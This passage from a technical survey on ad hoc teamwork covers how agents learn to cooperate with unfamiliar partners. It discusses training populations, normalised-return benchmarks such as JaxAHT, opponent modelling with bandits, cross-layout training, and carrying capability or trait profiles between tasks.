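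Good results with one kind of unfamiliar agent are weak evidence of good results with another. ToMnet predicted the behaviour of new networks almost as well as that of networks seen in training, but the new networks came from the same three species. The Pokémon agents of Grigsby and colleagues got much better at beating versions of themselves without improving consistently against people. In the ICRL4AHT benchmark, returns were somewhat higher with new learned partners than with scripted ones.

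The table does not rank agents by difficulty. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from their teammates. A hint about a red card may come to mean "play it" in one training run and "throw it away" in another. A partner trained from a new seed can therefore be very hard to play with, while a scripted cook that only carries onions may be easy. Difficulty also depends on the training population, because that script is hardly new to an ego agent that trained with an onion specialist.

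### Building a training population

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, runs the same cooperative training several times with different seeds and saves copies of the agents along the way. The ego agent then trains with all the saved copies, which range from clumsy early ones to skilled late ones. Li and colleagues, for example, built populations of 36 partners by saving three copies of each of 12 policies.

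Every run pursues the same reward, so FCP mostly finds conventions that reward alone leads to. Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), from 2023, instead looks for partners that need different responses. It trains each partner together with its own best response, then tries every response with every partner. If $M_{ij}$ is the return when the best response to partner $i$ plays with partner $j$, a simplified version of the objective is

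$$\sum_i M_{ii} - \lambda \sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much difference counts. Suppose two partners each earn 100 with their own best response. If they earn only 20 with each other's, the objective at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 200 − 20 = 180. If they earn 95 with each other's, it is 200 − 95 = 105. Training therefore favours the first pair, which forces the ego agent to learn two ways of playing.

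A partner can also raise this objective by sabotage, refusing to cooperate once it detects that it isn't playing with its own best response. This lowers the mismatched returns, but an ego agent gains little from practising with such a partner. CoMeDi, another 2023 method, reduces the problem by also training each new partner in situations where two conventions are mixed, and rewarding it for playing well there. ROTATE (2025) builds its population in rounds, each time adding a partner with which the current ego agent falls furthest short of a best response.

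Rahman, Cui and Stone point out in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that more variety among training partners does not always produce a more robust ego agent. They look for the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. Ten partners that all call for the same response require only one policy in this set, however different they look. Their method, LBRDiv, extends BRDiv with this aim.

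### Return normalised by the best response

Raw returns are hard to compare across partners, because a low return may reflect a poor ego agent or a partner with whom nobody could do well. A common remedy, which the ZSCEval benchmark proposed in 2024, is to divide the ego agent's return by the best response's return with the same partner:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\pi_i, \pi_j)}{J(BR(\pi_j), \pi_j)}.$$

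Here $J$ is the expected team return, $\pi_i$ is the ego agent's policy and $\pi_j$ is the partner's. Suppose a best response earns 200 points with a skilled cook and 20 with a weak one:

| | Skilled cook | Weak cook | Average return | Average normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent A | 180 | 4 | 92 | (0.90 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.55 |
| Ego agent B | 120 | 18 | 69 | (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 |

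Agent A earns more points, but B gets closer to what each partner allows. The choice of measure reverses the ranking.

The ranking also depends on how good the best response really is. Each delivered dish is worth 20 points, so the 20 points with the weak cook amount to one dish. If a better policy could have delivered three, the correct divisor would be 60. The averages would be 0.48 for A and 0.45 for B, putting A ahead of B again.

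### The JaxAHT comparison

The September 2026 version of *JaxAHT* uses this measure to compare methods in foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. Its test partners cover most of the range from agents trained with new random seeds to people.

In foraging, the scripted partners follow 12 strategies. Some decide the order of the food in advance, some choose the next item as they go, and one waits until the ego agent is beside an item before approaching it from another side. In Overcooked, one script handles onions, another handles plates and a third does the whole job alone. Hanabi has eight rule-based players, one of which makes risky plays once the deck is empty.

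The learned partners came from BRDiv, LBRDiv, CoMeDi and IPPO. In IPPO, each agent on a team runs its own reinforcement learning. The human-derived partners in Overcooked came from behavioural cloning on recorded games. For foraging, the researchers collected games from 180 people and trained a policy to earn reward while staying close to human play. Before training, they discarded games from people who stood idle too often, made too many failed moves or scored zero in most games, which left 1,299 of the 1,440 games. The resulting partner is probably more competent than the average participant, and unlike a person it has fixed weights.

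The main comparison is between LIAM, MeLIBA and plain reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. All three have the same recurrent architecture, so the plain learner has a memory too. Each was trained separately with an FCP population and a CoMeDi population. For each method and task, the researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings, chose the one that did best with a separate set of partners, and ran it with five random seeds.

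| Task | Training steps | LIAM against plain PPO | MeLIBA against plain PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 7 × 7 grid | 30 million | Similar | Similar |
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid | 30 million | Similar | Similar |
| Small Hanabi | 30 million | Much lower | Much lower |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 30 million | Higher | Much higher |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 60 million | No clear gain | Much higher |

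*JaxAHT* reports this lead for MeLIBA in Overcooked with both training populations in its discussion, but in the summary beside the results it reports a benefit from agent modelling only with the more varied CoMeDi population. The evidence for MeLIBA is therefore stronger with CoMeDi partners than with FCP partners.

The researchers explain the pattern by the roles agents take. In a kitchen, an ego agent should handle the plates if its partner carries onions, and carry onions if its partner handles the plates, so the best response changes sharply with the partner. They suspect that it is hard to represent all these responses in a policy without a separate summary of the partner's behaviour.

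This explanation fits the kitchens better than Hanabi. The researchers paired every best response with every test partner, and in all three games most partners did best with their own best response. Knowing the partner should therefore help in Hanabi too, yet both agent models lowered returns there. The researchers suggest that the extra training objective may have interfered with learning to earn reward. If so, the Hanabi result reflects how these two methods train, and a better-trained model might still help.

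A second comparison covers the ways of building a population, including "unified" methods such as ROTATE that train the partners and the ego agent together. Each method had a total budget of 195 million steps, or 390 million in Coordination Ring. ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each was best on at least one task. FCP's success is surprising because researchers had developed several of the other methods to fix its lack of variety. The authors suspect that earlier comparisons controlled computing budgets less strictly. Scores also varied widely between settings of a single method, so a rival's lead in an older paper may partly reflect more careful tuning.

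The weakest method was often COLE, which picks out the partners in its population that the ego agent cooperates with worst. It did best with IPPO partners, which suggests that its own population consisted largely of similar agents. Evaluating with only those partners would have made COLE look much better.

The same caution applies to the headline averages. For an ego agent trained with FCP, the IPPO test partners are new seeds of a familiar algorithm, while the scripts and human-derived policies are much less familiar. The average weights every partner equally, so it depends on how many of each kind the suite contains.

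### Best responses that could be beaten

For most test partners, nobody knows the true best response. JaxAHT estimated it by training a PPO agent with that partner alone for 10 million steps. It then paired every resulting agent with every partner and kept the highest return for each partner. For some scripted foraging partners, the researchers could program the best response directly.

Even so, some ego agents from the benchmark beat these estimates with partners they had never met, occasionally by a wide margin. In the example above, an ego agent that averaged 30 points with the weak cook would get a normalised return of 1.5.

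The researchers attribute this to generalisation. Some partners are hard to learn with from scratch because a beginner rarely earns any reward with them, so an agent that has already learned to cook with others has an advantage. Training time may also have contributed, since the ego agents trained for 30 or 60 million steps. But they divided those steps among a population and had no practice with the new partner, so longer training is unlikely to be the full explanation.

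Underestimating best responses also affects methods that rely on them, such as BRDiv. Two partners may seem to need different responses only because training found a poor response to each. The researchers recommend testing how sensitive such methods are to this error, and suggest starting the search for a best response from a generally capable agent.

### Playing with people

A policy copied from human games can't reproduce the way people get annoyed or change their minds when the ego agent does something odd. Only live studies test these reactions directly, and the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues is one of the larger ones in this area.

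Their system, TALENTS, starts each game with equal weight on every cluster of playing styles. After each move by the partner, it updates the weights in two steps. If cluster $c$ gave that move probability $p_c$, then

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p_c^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate and $K$ is the number of clusters. At $\eta = 1$, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second, called fixed share, gives a small part of the total weight back to all the clusters equally, so none of them ever drops to zero.

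Fixed share matters when a partner changes style. Suppose there are two clusters, and each move is three times as likely under the partner's current style as under the other. After 50 moves, Bayes' rule gives odds of about $7 \times 10^{23}$ to 1 in favour of the current style. If the partner then switches, it takes 50 moves in the new style to return to even odds. With fixed share at $\alpha = 0.02$, the new style becomes the more likely one after four moves. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing a simulated partner halfway through a game, at step 1,200 according to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the system. Without fixed share, the system's estimate stayed on the first partner's style, and reward fell in the second half.

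In the human study, each participant played a four-minute round of a modified Overcooked with each of three agents. One was TALENTS. Another was a population best response, which learns a single policy for a whole population of partners. The third was GAMMA, which trains with artificial partners from a generative model. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed because a faster agent could have raised the score without cooperating better.

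TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than the other two agents. Participants also rated it more trustworthy and more fluent to work with than the population best response, but Li and colleagues report no significant advantage over GAMMA in these ratings. The researchers excluded some of the 119 participants for inactivity or failing attention checks. Judging by the published statistics, about 85 people appear to have remained in the score comparison and just over 60 in the ratings.

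With simulated partners, the outcome depended strongly on the kitchen. The partners were 12 held-out agents that researchers had trained to prefer particular jobs, such as boiling rice or washing dishes:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Population best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

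These partners were only moderately new to TALENTS, because its encoder had trained on games by other agents of the same kind.

Forced Coordination is the exception. It has the strictest division of labour, so the result seems to contradict the idea that agent models help when roles matter. Li and colleagues suspect that TALENTS adapts too readily to poor partners in a kitchen where each player must stick to its job. Alternatively, there may be less to infer when the layout assigns the jobs.

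The human study included Forced Coordination as well as the open and hallway kitchens. Its main test averages over all three, so it doesn't show whether the simple policy also won in Forced Coordination when paired with people.

### The risk of trusting a wrong model

Fixed share limits how long TALENTS can stay wrong about a partner's style, but its clusters still come from training. If the style is entirely new, the method guarantees performance no worse than that of the best response to the closest known style. That may be good enough when the difference between the styles is harmless, but an opponent in a competitive game can exploit the difference.

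Against the rock-paper-scissors player who mostly showed rock, the frequency model recommended paper, which should earn 0.5 points per round. If the opponent switches to scissors, the ego agent loses one point every round. It can hedge by playing paper with probability $q$ and choosing at random otherwise. The expected gain is $0.5q$ if the model is right, and the worst possible loss is $q$. At $q = 0.4$, for example, the expected gain is 0.2 and the worst possible loss is 0.4.

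*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes two ways an opponent model can go wrong. The first is a wrong assumption about how the opponent behaves. For example, a poker player might start very conservatively, then turn aggressive once the other side begins to exploit this, without having planned it as a trick. The second is noise, because a few bad hands can make any player look timid. *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022) deals with both by keeping the opponent model close to equilibrium play unless the evidence supports a different model.

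Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy When Sure and Conservative When Uncertain About the Opponents*, leave the model alone and decide when to use it. Their method, GSCU, has four parts:

1. Before play, it learns embeddings of opponent policies.
2. It trains a single policy that takes an embedding as input and plays the best response to that opponent.
3. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over the current opponent's embedding and updates it as evidence arrives. The "greedy" policy responds to this estimate.
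4. It repeatedly chooses between the greedy policy and a fixed conservative one, using an adversarial bandit algorithm.

A bandit algorithm chooses among several options and learns only the payoff of the one it picked. It is called adversarial if its guarantee holds even when the payoffs change over time in the worst possible way. The best-known adversarial bandit algorithm, Exp3, gives each option a weight and usually picks options with higher weights, but sometimes picks at random. It then raises the chosen option's weight according to the payoff divided by the probability of picking that option. A payoff of 1 from an option with a 10 per cent chance of being picked therefore counts as 10, which makes up for how rarely the algorithm tries that option.

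GSCU chooses between policies based on which has been receiving higher rewards and, despite its name, not directly on how sure it is about the opponent. This is sensible, because a confident estimate can be badly wrong, and a wrong estimate does no harm if it happens to lead to the right response.

This protection lowers the agent's payoff, since the agent can find out which policy is better only by playing both. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Exp3's expected total over $T$ rounds falls short of the total from always playing the better of two options by at most $2.63\sqrt{2T\ln 2}$. This bound is 22 points in 50 rounds (44 per cent of the maximum total), 98 in 1,000 (10 per cent) and 979 in 100,000 (1 per cent). The actual loss is often smaller, but the guarantee is weak when the agents meet for only a few rounds.

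The guarantee also does not fully cover an opponent that reacts to the ego agent. It compares the agent's total with what the better policy would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made, but an adaptive opponent might have made different moves if the ego agent had played conservatively from the start.

Fu and colleagues prove that switching between the two policies has a better bound on regret (the total shortfall) than always playing either one. GSCU outperformed earlier methods in their experiments, which used Kuhn poker and a predator game and included familiar opponents, new ones, a mixture of the two, and opponents that adapted during play. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* takes much the same approach and adds a lower bound on the expected reward from the policy that targets the opponent.

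A safe policy is easier to define in poker than in a cooperative cooking game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain average payoff against any opponent. Equilibrium strategies give no such guarantee in cooperative games, because the right action can depend on what the partner does. For example, waiting at a narrow door works well if the other person goes first, but if both people always wait, neither gets through. A best response to a population of partners is a reasonable substitute, because it works tolerably with many of them. In Forced Coordination, an agent that could fall back on such a policy would have earned more than TALENTS did.

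### Whether an explicit model is necessary

Training an ordinary policy with memory on a sufficiently varied population may be enough for it to handle partners it did not meet in training. The policy should then learn from reward alone to tell apart partners that call for different responses, as the recurrent cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues did.

*JaxAHT* provides some of the best evidence for this view, because it compares a plain learner with two that model other agents explicitly, and all three have the same recurrent architecture, training partners and number of training steps. Explicit modelling did not improve results in foraging and made them worse in Hanabi. The way the training population was built accounted on its own for large differences between ego agents, although most of them trained with plain PPO.

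But on the same terms, MeLIBA clearly beat the plain learner in both kitchens, so memory and reward were not enough there. More training or more partners might have closed the gap, since a recurrent policy can in principle learn anything MeLIBA's encoder does. With the training and partners used, a separate objective of predicting the partner made the useful information easier to learn. LIAM had the same objective but showed a clear gain in only one kitchen, so the model's design matters too.

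The human study is less informative on this point. TALENTS did better than a population best response when playing with real people, but the two were trained with different partners, and only TALENTS had a model of its partner. Li and colleagues also don't say whether the best-response policy had a memory.

Explicit partner models and plain recurrent policies both need varied training partners. Training only with onion carriers does not teach an encoder to represent other behaviour, or a recurrent policy to respond to it. With a limited budget, it therefore makes sense to train a plain recurrent policy with varied partners first, then add an explicit model if the best response changes sharply from one partner to the next.

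## Reusing a model of an agent in another task

Suppose a robot has spent a week cooking with a partner who is slow but careful, taking twice as long as most people to carry a pot of soup but never spilling any. The next week, they have to load crates into a van. What the robot learned about its partner should help, but a model trained to predict the partner's next cooking action can't be applied to loading crates.

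Researchers use the word "transfer" for three quite different things:

- using one embedding for several purposes in the same environment, as Grover and colleagues did when they used wrestlers' embeddings both to predict results and to inform a new wrestler's policy
- keeping a model when the layout changes but the rules and actions stay the same
- carrying knowledge of an individual into a task with other actions and goals, as the robot has to do here

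Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. In the ICRL4AHT benchmark, for example, the trained agents scored below random play in a new kitchen layout.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Most methods for cooperating with strangers train in one layout with many partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the reverse. Their method, CEC, trains a single policy with a copy of itself, in a different layout each time. If $S(\pi_j, \pi_i, m)$ is the team's score when ego policy $\pi_i$ plays with partner $\pi_j$ in layout $m$, the two strategies maximise

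$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_j}\left[S(\pi_j, \pi_i, m)\right]}_{\text{many partners, one layout}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[S(\pi_i, \pi_i, m)\right]}_{\text{one partner, many layouts}}.$$

Training an agent on new layouts can prepare it for new partners. In one small game, a red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. If the squares never move, two copies of an agent can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. When the squares and starting positions change every game, no fixed route works, so an agent earns more by reacting to where the other is heading.

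CEC agents scored 0.931 with new partners on the standard version of this game, which they had not trained on. An agent that responded perfectly would score 0.955. FCP agents, which trained with many partners on the standard version, coped with some new partners but failed when the squares were in different positions.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. They trained every method for three billion steps and tested its agents with partners from other runs of the same method. In the five standard kitchens, CEC did better than FCP and a stronger method called E3T, even though both had trained there and CEC had not. E3T trains an agent with a partly random copy of itself and has the agent predict its partner's actions. In 100 new kitchens, FCP and E3T earned no reward.

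The results with people were more mixed. In a study with 80 participants, CEC scored higher than FCP but lower than E3T in two kitchens where FCP and E3T had trained and CEC had not. Participants still rated CEC the best partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC may lose points by adapting to people who are playing badly. Further training in a single kitchen improved CEC's scores with new partners there but lowered its scores in other new kitchens.

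Varied layouts don't remove every convention, because some arbitrary rules work in every layout. Suppose two agents earn a reward only when they stand on the same one of two goals. If both follow the rule "always take the goal further left", they succeed wherever the goals are, but the rule fails with a partner that always goes right. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested CEC on a game of this kind. CEC handled new goal positions well with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with a new partner.

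CECP varies both the partners and the layouts. It first trains six CEC agents and saves each at three stages of training. It then trains the ego agent with all of these saved partners across many layouts. The ego agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, CEC scored about half as much as CECP.

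CECP also outscored CEC in Overcooked, including with 73 human participants. That comparison did not include E3T, which had beaten CEC with people. Some of CECP's lead over CEC may come from extra computation, because it has to train its partners before it trains the ego agent. But variety alone doesn't explain the result. According to Zhang and colleagues, the CEC researchers had already combined varied partners and layouts with standard networks, with poor results. CECP's scores with new partners were also clearly lower when it trained without next-state prediction.

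A designer can get some of the same variety from a single layout. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates virtual environments by blocking some of the game's states, which exposes the ego agent to partners that play imperfectly.

All of these methods prepare an agent to work with strangers in new places, but they give less evidence about whether it can remember a particular partner. CECP comes closest, because a simple classifier could tell from its embedding whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier became more accurate as the episode went on. With people, its estimate loosely matched how much experience they said they had with the game. An estimate of a partner's skill could be worth reusing in another kitchen, or even in a different task.

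### Looking up what others did

MRDG is a method for handling new layouts, teammates and opponents together. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, describe how it works:

1. During training, a memory stores what the other agents observed and did. An encoder translates their observations into the same features as the ego agent's own.
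2. At each step, MRDG searches the memory for situations like the ego agent's current one. For each of the other agents, it takes the action that was most common in those situations.
3. It adds a code for that agent's place in the team.
4. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns this information into the first two layers of the ego agent's policy.

The ego agent's policy changes with what the other agents are likely to do. After training on StarCraft battles with three and eight units a side, MRDG won 76 per cent of battles in which its side had five units against six. The best of three earlier methods won 58 per cent. In Overcooked, after training in four of the five standard kitchens, it scored 205 in the fifth, compared with 162 for the best competing method.

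MRDG also came first in six Melting Pot games, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how it was trained. According to the main text, the agent trained on all six games, while according to the appendix, it trained on five and was tested on the sixth. Only the appendix's setup would show that MRDG can handle a new game. The hypernetwork mattered in the stag hunt, where removing it cut the reward from 14.6 to 7.0.

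MRDG mostly retrieves general knowledge. It searches by the ego agent's situation, and the published procedure fills the memory during training, so it returns what earlier agents tended to do in such a situation. That can be a good guess about a stranger, but it doesn't preserve what the robot learned about its slow but careful partner. The method would also fail at the van, where the stored situations look nothing like the current one and the stored actions don't exist.

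### Why a policy embedding is tied to its task

Embeddings of individual agents have the same difficulty, because a policy ties particular actions to particular observations. The decoder for a cooking game, $\pi_\phi(a \mid o, z)$, takes an observation $o$ that contains pots and onions and outputs probabilities for actions such as "put the onion in the pot". At the van, both $o$ and $a$ are different. The embedding $z$ is still available, but it is meaningful only as input to the decoder trained with it.

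The embedding may also lack information that the new task needs. If nothing in the kitchen weighs more than five kilograms, the partner's behaviour there can't show whether the partner can lift 20. Training also doesn't require the encoder to keep observable facts that its prediction target doesn't depend on.

A new decoder could learn to read old embeddings. It would need records of many individuals who had both cooked and loaded vans, from which it could learn, for example, that slow cooks tend to be slow loaders. Without such records, the robot needs a description of its partner in terms that apply to both tasks. There are several candidates:

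| What might carry over | What the robot saw in the kitchen | What it could expect at the van | How this could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The partner can lift a full pot | The partner can lift a crate of the same weight | The crate may need a different grip |
| Preferences | The partner takes a longer route to avoid spills | The partner takes the safer route with fragile crates | A dropped crate may matter less than spilled soup |
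| Traits | The partner is reliable but slow | Fragile loads suit the partner better than urgent ones | The partner may be slow only at cooking |
| Conventions | The partner always goes through the door first | The partner goes first at the van too | The van may have room for both |

Preferences are hard to carry over to another task. Suppose the longer route takes ten extra seconds and lowers the chance of a spill from 10 per cent to zero. A partner who takes it is willing to spend at least 100 seconds to prevent one spill. The robot can't infer from this how long the partner would spend to prevent a dropped crate, so it would have to assume a figure. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, argue that most learned preferences transfer poorly because they are specific to the task in which the agent learned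 them.

### Conventions that survive a change of task

A convention is one of several equally good solutions that partners have settled on. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues tested whether people keep their conventions when the task changes (*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, 2021). In their game, two players who can't communicate each choose an option, and they score only if both choose the same good one. Twenty-three pairs practised on three problems and then got three new ones.

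Two of the new problems had two good options each. One had the same pair of good options as a practice problem, and the other had a new combination. Players agreed on their first try much more often with the repeated pair.

Shih and colleagues built a network that separates what the task requires from what a partner is used to. A task module gives each action a probability $g(a \mid s)$ and passes a summary $z$ of the situation to a separate module for each partner $j$. The ego agent's policy multiplies the two:

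$$\pi_j(a \mid s) \propto g(a \mid s)\, g_j(a \mid z).$$

Suppose two doors are equally good, but the ego agent usually takes the left one with this partner. The task module gives each door a probability of 0.5, and the partner module gives the left door 0.9, so their normalised product is also 0.9 for the left. If the left door is now blocked, the task module might give it only 0.02. The normalised product is then 0.84 for the right door, so the rules of the task override the habit.

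For a new task, the researchers retrain the task module with some of the old partners and keep every partner module fixed. The other old partners can then use the new task module without further practice. This worked better than a similar network that was not trained to separate the two modules. However, the researchers used handwritten partners to ensure that the conventions persisted, and the tasks differed only in their rewards. The network cannot recognise similar objects across tasks, such as a van door and a kitchen door.

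### Estimating what a partner can do

Tisnikar and colleagues model a partner's capabilities instead. Their method, CE-CM, describes the partner with a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as "can pick things up in the study". If the partner lacks an ability that an action needs, the action changes nothing. After each shared task, CE-CM updates its estimate:

1. It draws 500 candidate lists at random.
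2. For each candidate, a planning program works out how the two agents would have done the task if the candidate were correct.
3. CE-CM keeps the candidates whose plans are close enough to what actually happened, and adds them to those it kept after earlier tasks.
4. It credits the partner with an ability if more than half of all the kept candidates include it.

The robot then plans the next task for both agents and carries out only its own part. The method needs no earlier partners to train on, but the goal, the rewards and the way each ability affects the task must be known.

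Pooling the candidates in step 3 can give a different estimate from Bayes' rule. Suppose 20 candidates fit a task in the study, and only two of them include the ability to pick things up there, so the estimate is 10 per cent. Then 100 candidates fit the next task, which doesn't involve the study. If the prior gives each ability an 80 per cent chance, as in one of the experiments, about 80 of these will include the ability. The pooled share is now about 82 out of 120, or 68 per cent, so CE-CM models the partner as having the ability. Bayes' rule would leave the estimate at 10 per cent, because the second task contained no evidence about the ability.

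This did little harm in the first test, TidyUP, where a robot and a simulated person tidy a home with five rooms. The list had 20 abilities, and the error was close to zero after five tasks. The simulated person could overrule the robot when their plans conflicted. When the person could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, the share of overruled actions fell from about 75 per cent to below 5 per cent. When the person was more capable, the share stayed higher, at just under 30 per cent.

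The second test used a version of Overcooked with three layouts, three recipes and ten abilities. After five tasks, CE-CM was wrong about roughly two of the ten abilities. It assigned far fewer impossible actions to the partner, even in new combinations of layout and recipe. But for two of the three types of partner, the number of overruled actions hardly changed; knowing that a partner can chop and carry plates is not enough to predict which they will do next.

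The problem was worse with people, because they rarely followed the one plan that CE-CM expected. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 people, who played with some abilities switched off. CE-CM rejected nearly every candidate and misjudged 46 to 75 per cent of the abilities, depending on which ones were missing. A second version, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 different plans for each candidate and keeps the candidate if any of them fits. This lowered the error to between 27 and 39 per cent.

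The improvement is large, but it may not be enough to be useful. According to the published lists, two of the three types of partner lacked three of the ten abilities. Assuming that these partners had all ten abilities would have given an error of 30 per cent, compared with CE-CM-Div's errors of 29 and 27 per cent. The study used recordings, so it did not test whether the estimates would have improved teamwork with people.

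The tasks in each test also had much in common. In TidyUP, the rooms, objects and actions stayed the same, and only the starting positions and goals changed. A list of abilities such as "can wash things in the kitchen" would not help at the van. A designer could write a longer list that covered both jobs, but would then have to specify which actions each ability allows in each job, much as earlier methods needed handwritten priors. Even then, CE-CM would describe the slow but careful partner in the same way as a fast and clumsy one, because both can do everything on the list.

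### Carrying a personality profile between games

Traits can express that difference. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and gives brief evidence for each rating. Four traits concern warmth, such as trustworthiness, and four concern competence, including reliability and efficiency. The profile then goes into the prompt for later decisions. The careful cook would score high on reliability and low on efficiency, and both traits apply to handling crates as well as to making soup.

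The researchers tested whether a profile from one game helps in another, using the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare gets 2 whatever the other does. The opponents were scripts with fixed settings for how often they chose the cooperative action and how often they carried out their choice successfully.

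A small language model, Qwen3-8B, played one game and wrote a profile of its opponent. It then played the other game against the same opponent, with the profile in its prompt but no further updates. In every round, the researchers also asked it whether the opponent was competent and whether it was cooperative. The table gives its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect:

| Game being played | Trait | No profile | Profile updated during this game | Profile from the other game |
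|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Competence | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Stag hunt | Competence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

A profile formed in the stag hunt worked about as well in the prisoner's dilemma as one formed there. A profile formed in the prisoner's dilemma lost most of its benefit in the stag hunt, partly because it was kept fixed. In a separate experiment, a fixed profile from an earlier stag hunt scored 0.70 for cooperation in a new stag hunt, so the change of game seems to account for the further drop to 0.59. The profiles also helped the model choose better moves in the early rounds, before it had seen much of the opponent's play.

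Abdurahman and colleagues caution that the two games have a similar structure, and that further tests are needed on tasks with more varied structures. The opponents' profiles were also unusually easy to transfer, because each script kept the same two settings in both games. Real players may be less consistent. A self-interested player who trusts their partner will hunt the stag, for a payoff of 5 instead of 2, but can still gain by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. A profile from the stag hunt would wrongly describe this player as cooperative.

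Even an accurate profile can go out of date. When the researchers changed the opponent's traits halfway through a stag hunt, the model's score for competence was 0.59 with a profile and 0.71 without one, even though the model kept updating the profile. They suggest giving recent behaviour more weight. The robot at the van would then start by assuming that its partner is slow, but quickly drop that assumption if the partner moved the crates faster than it had moved the soup.
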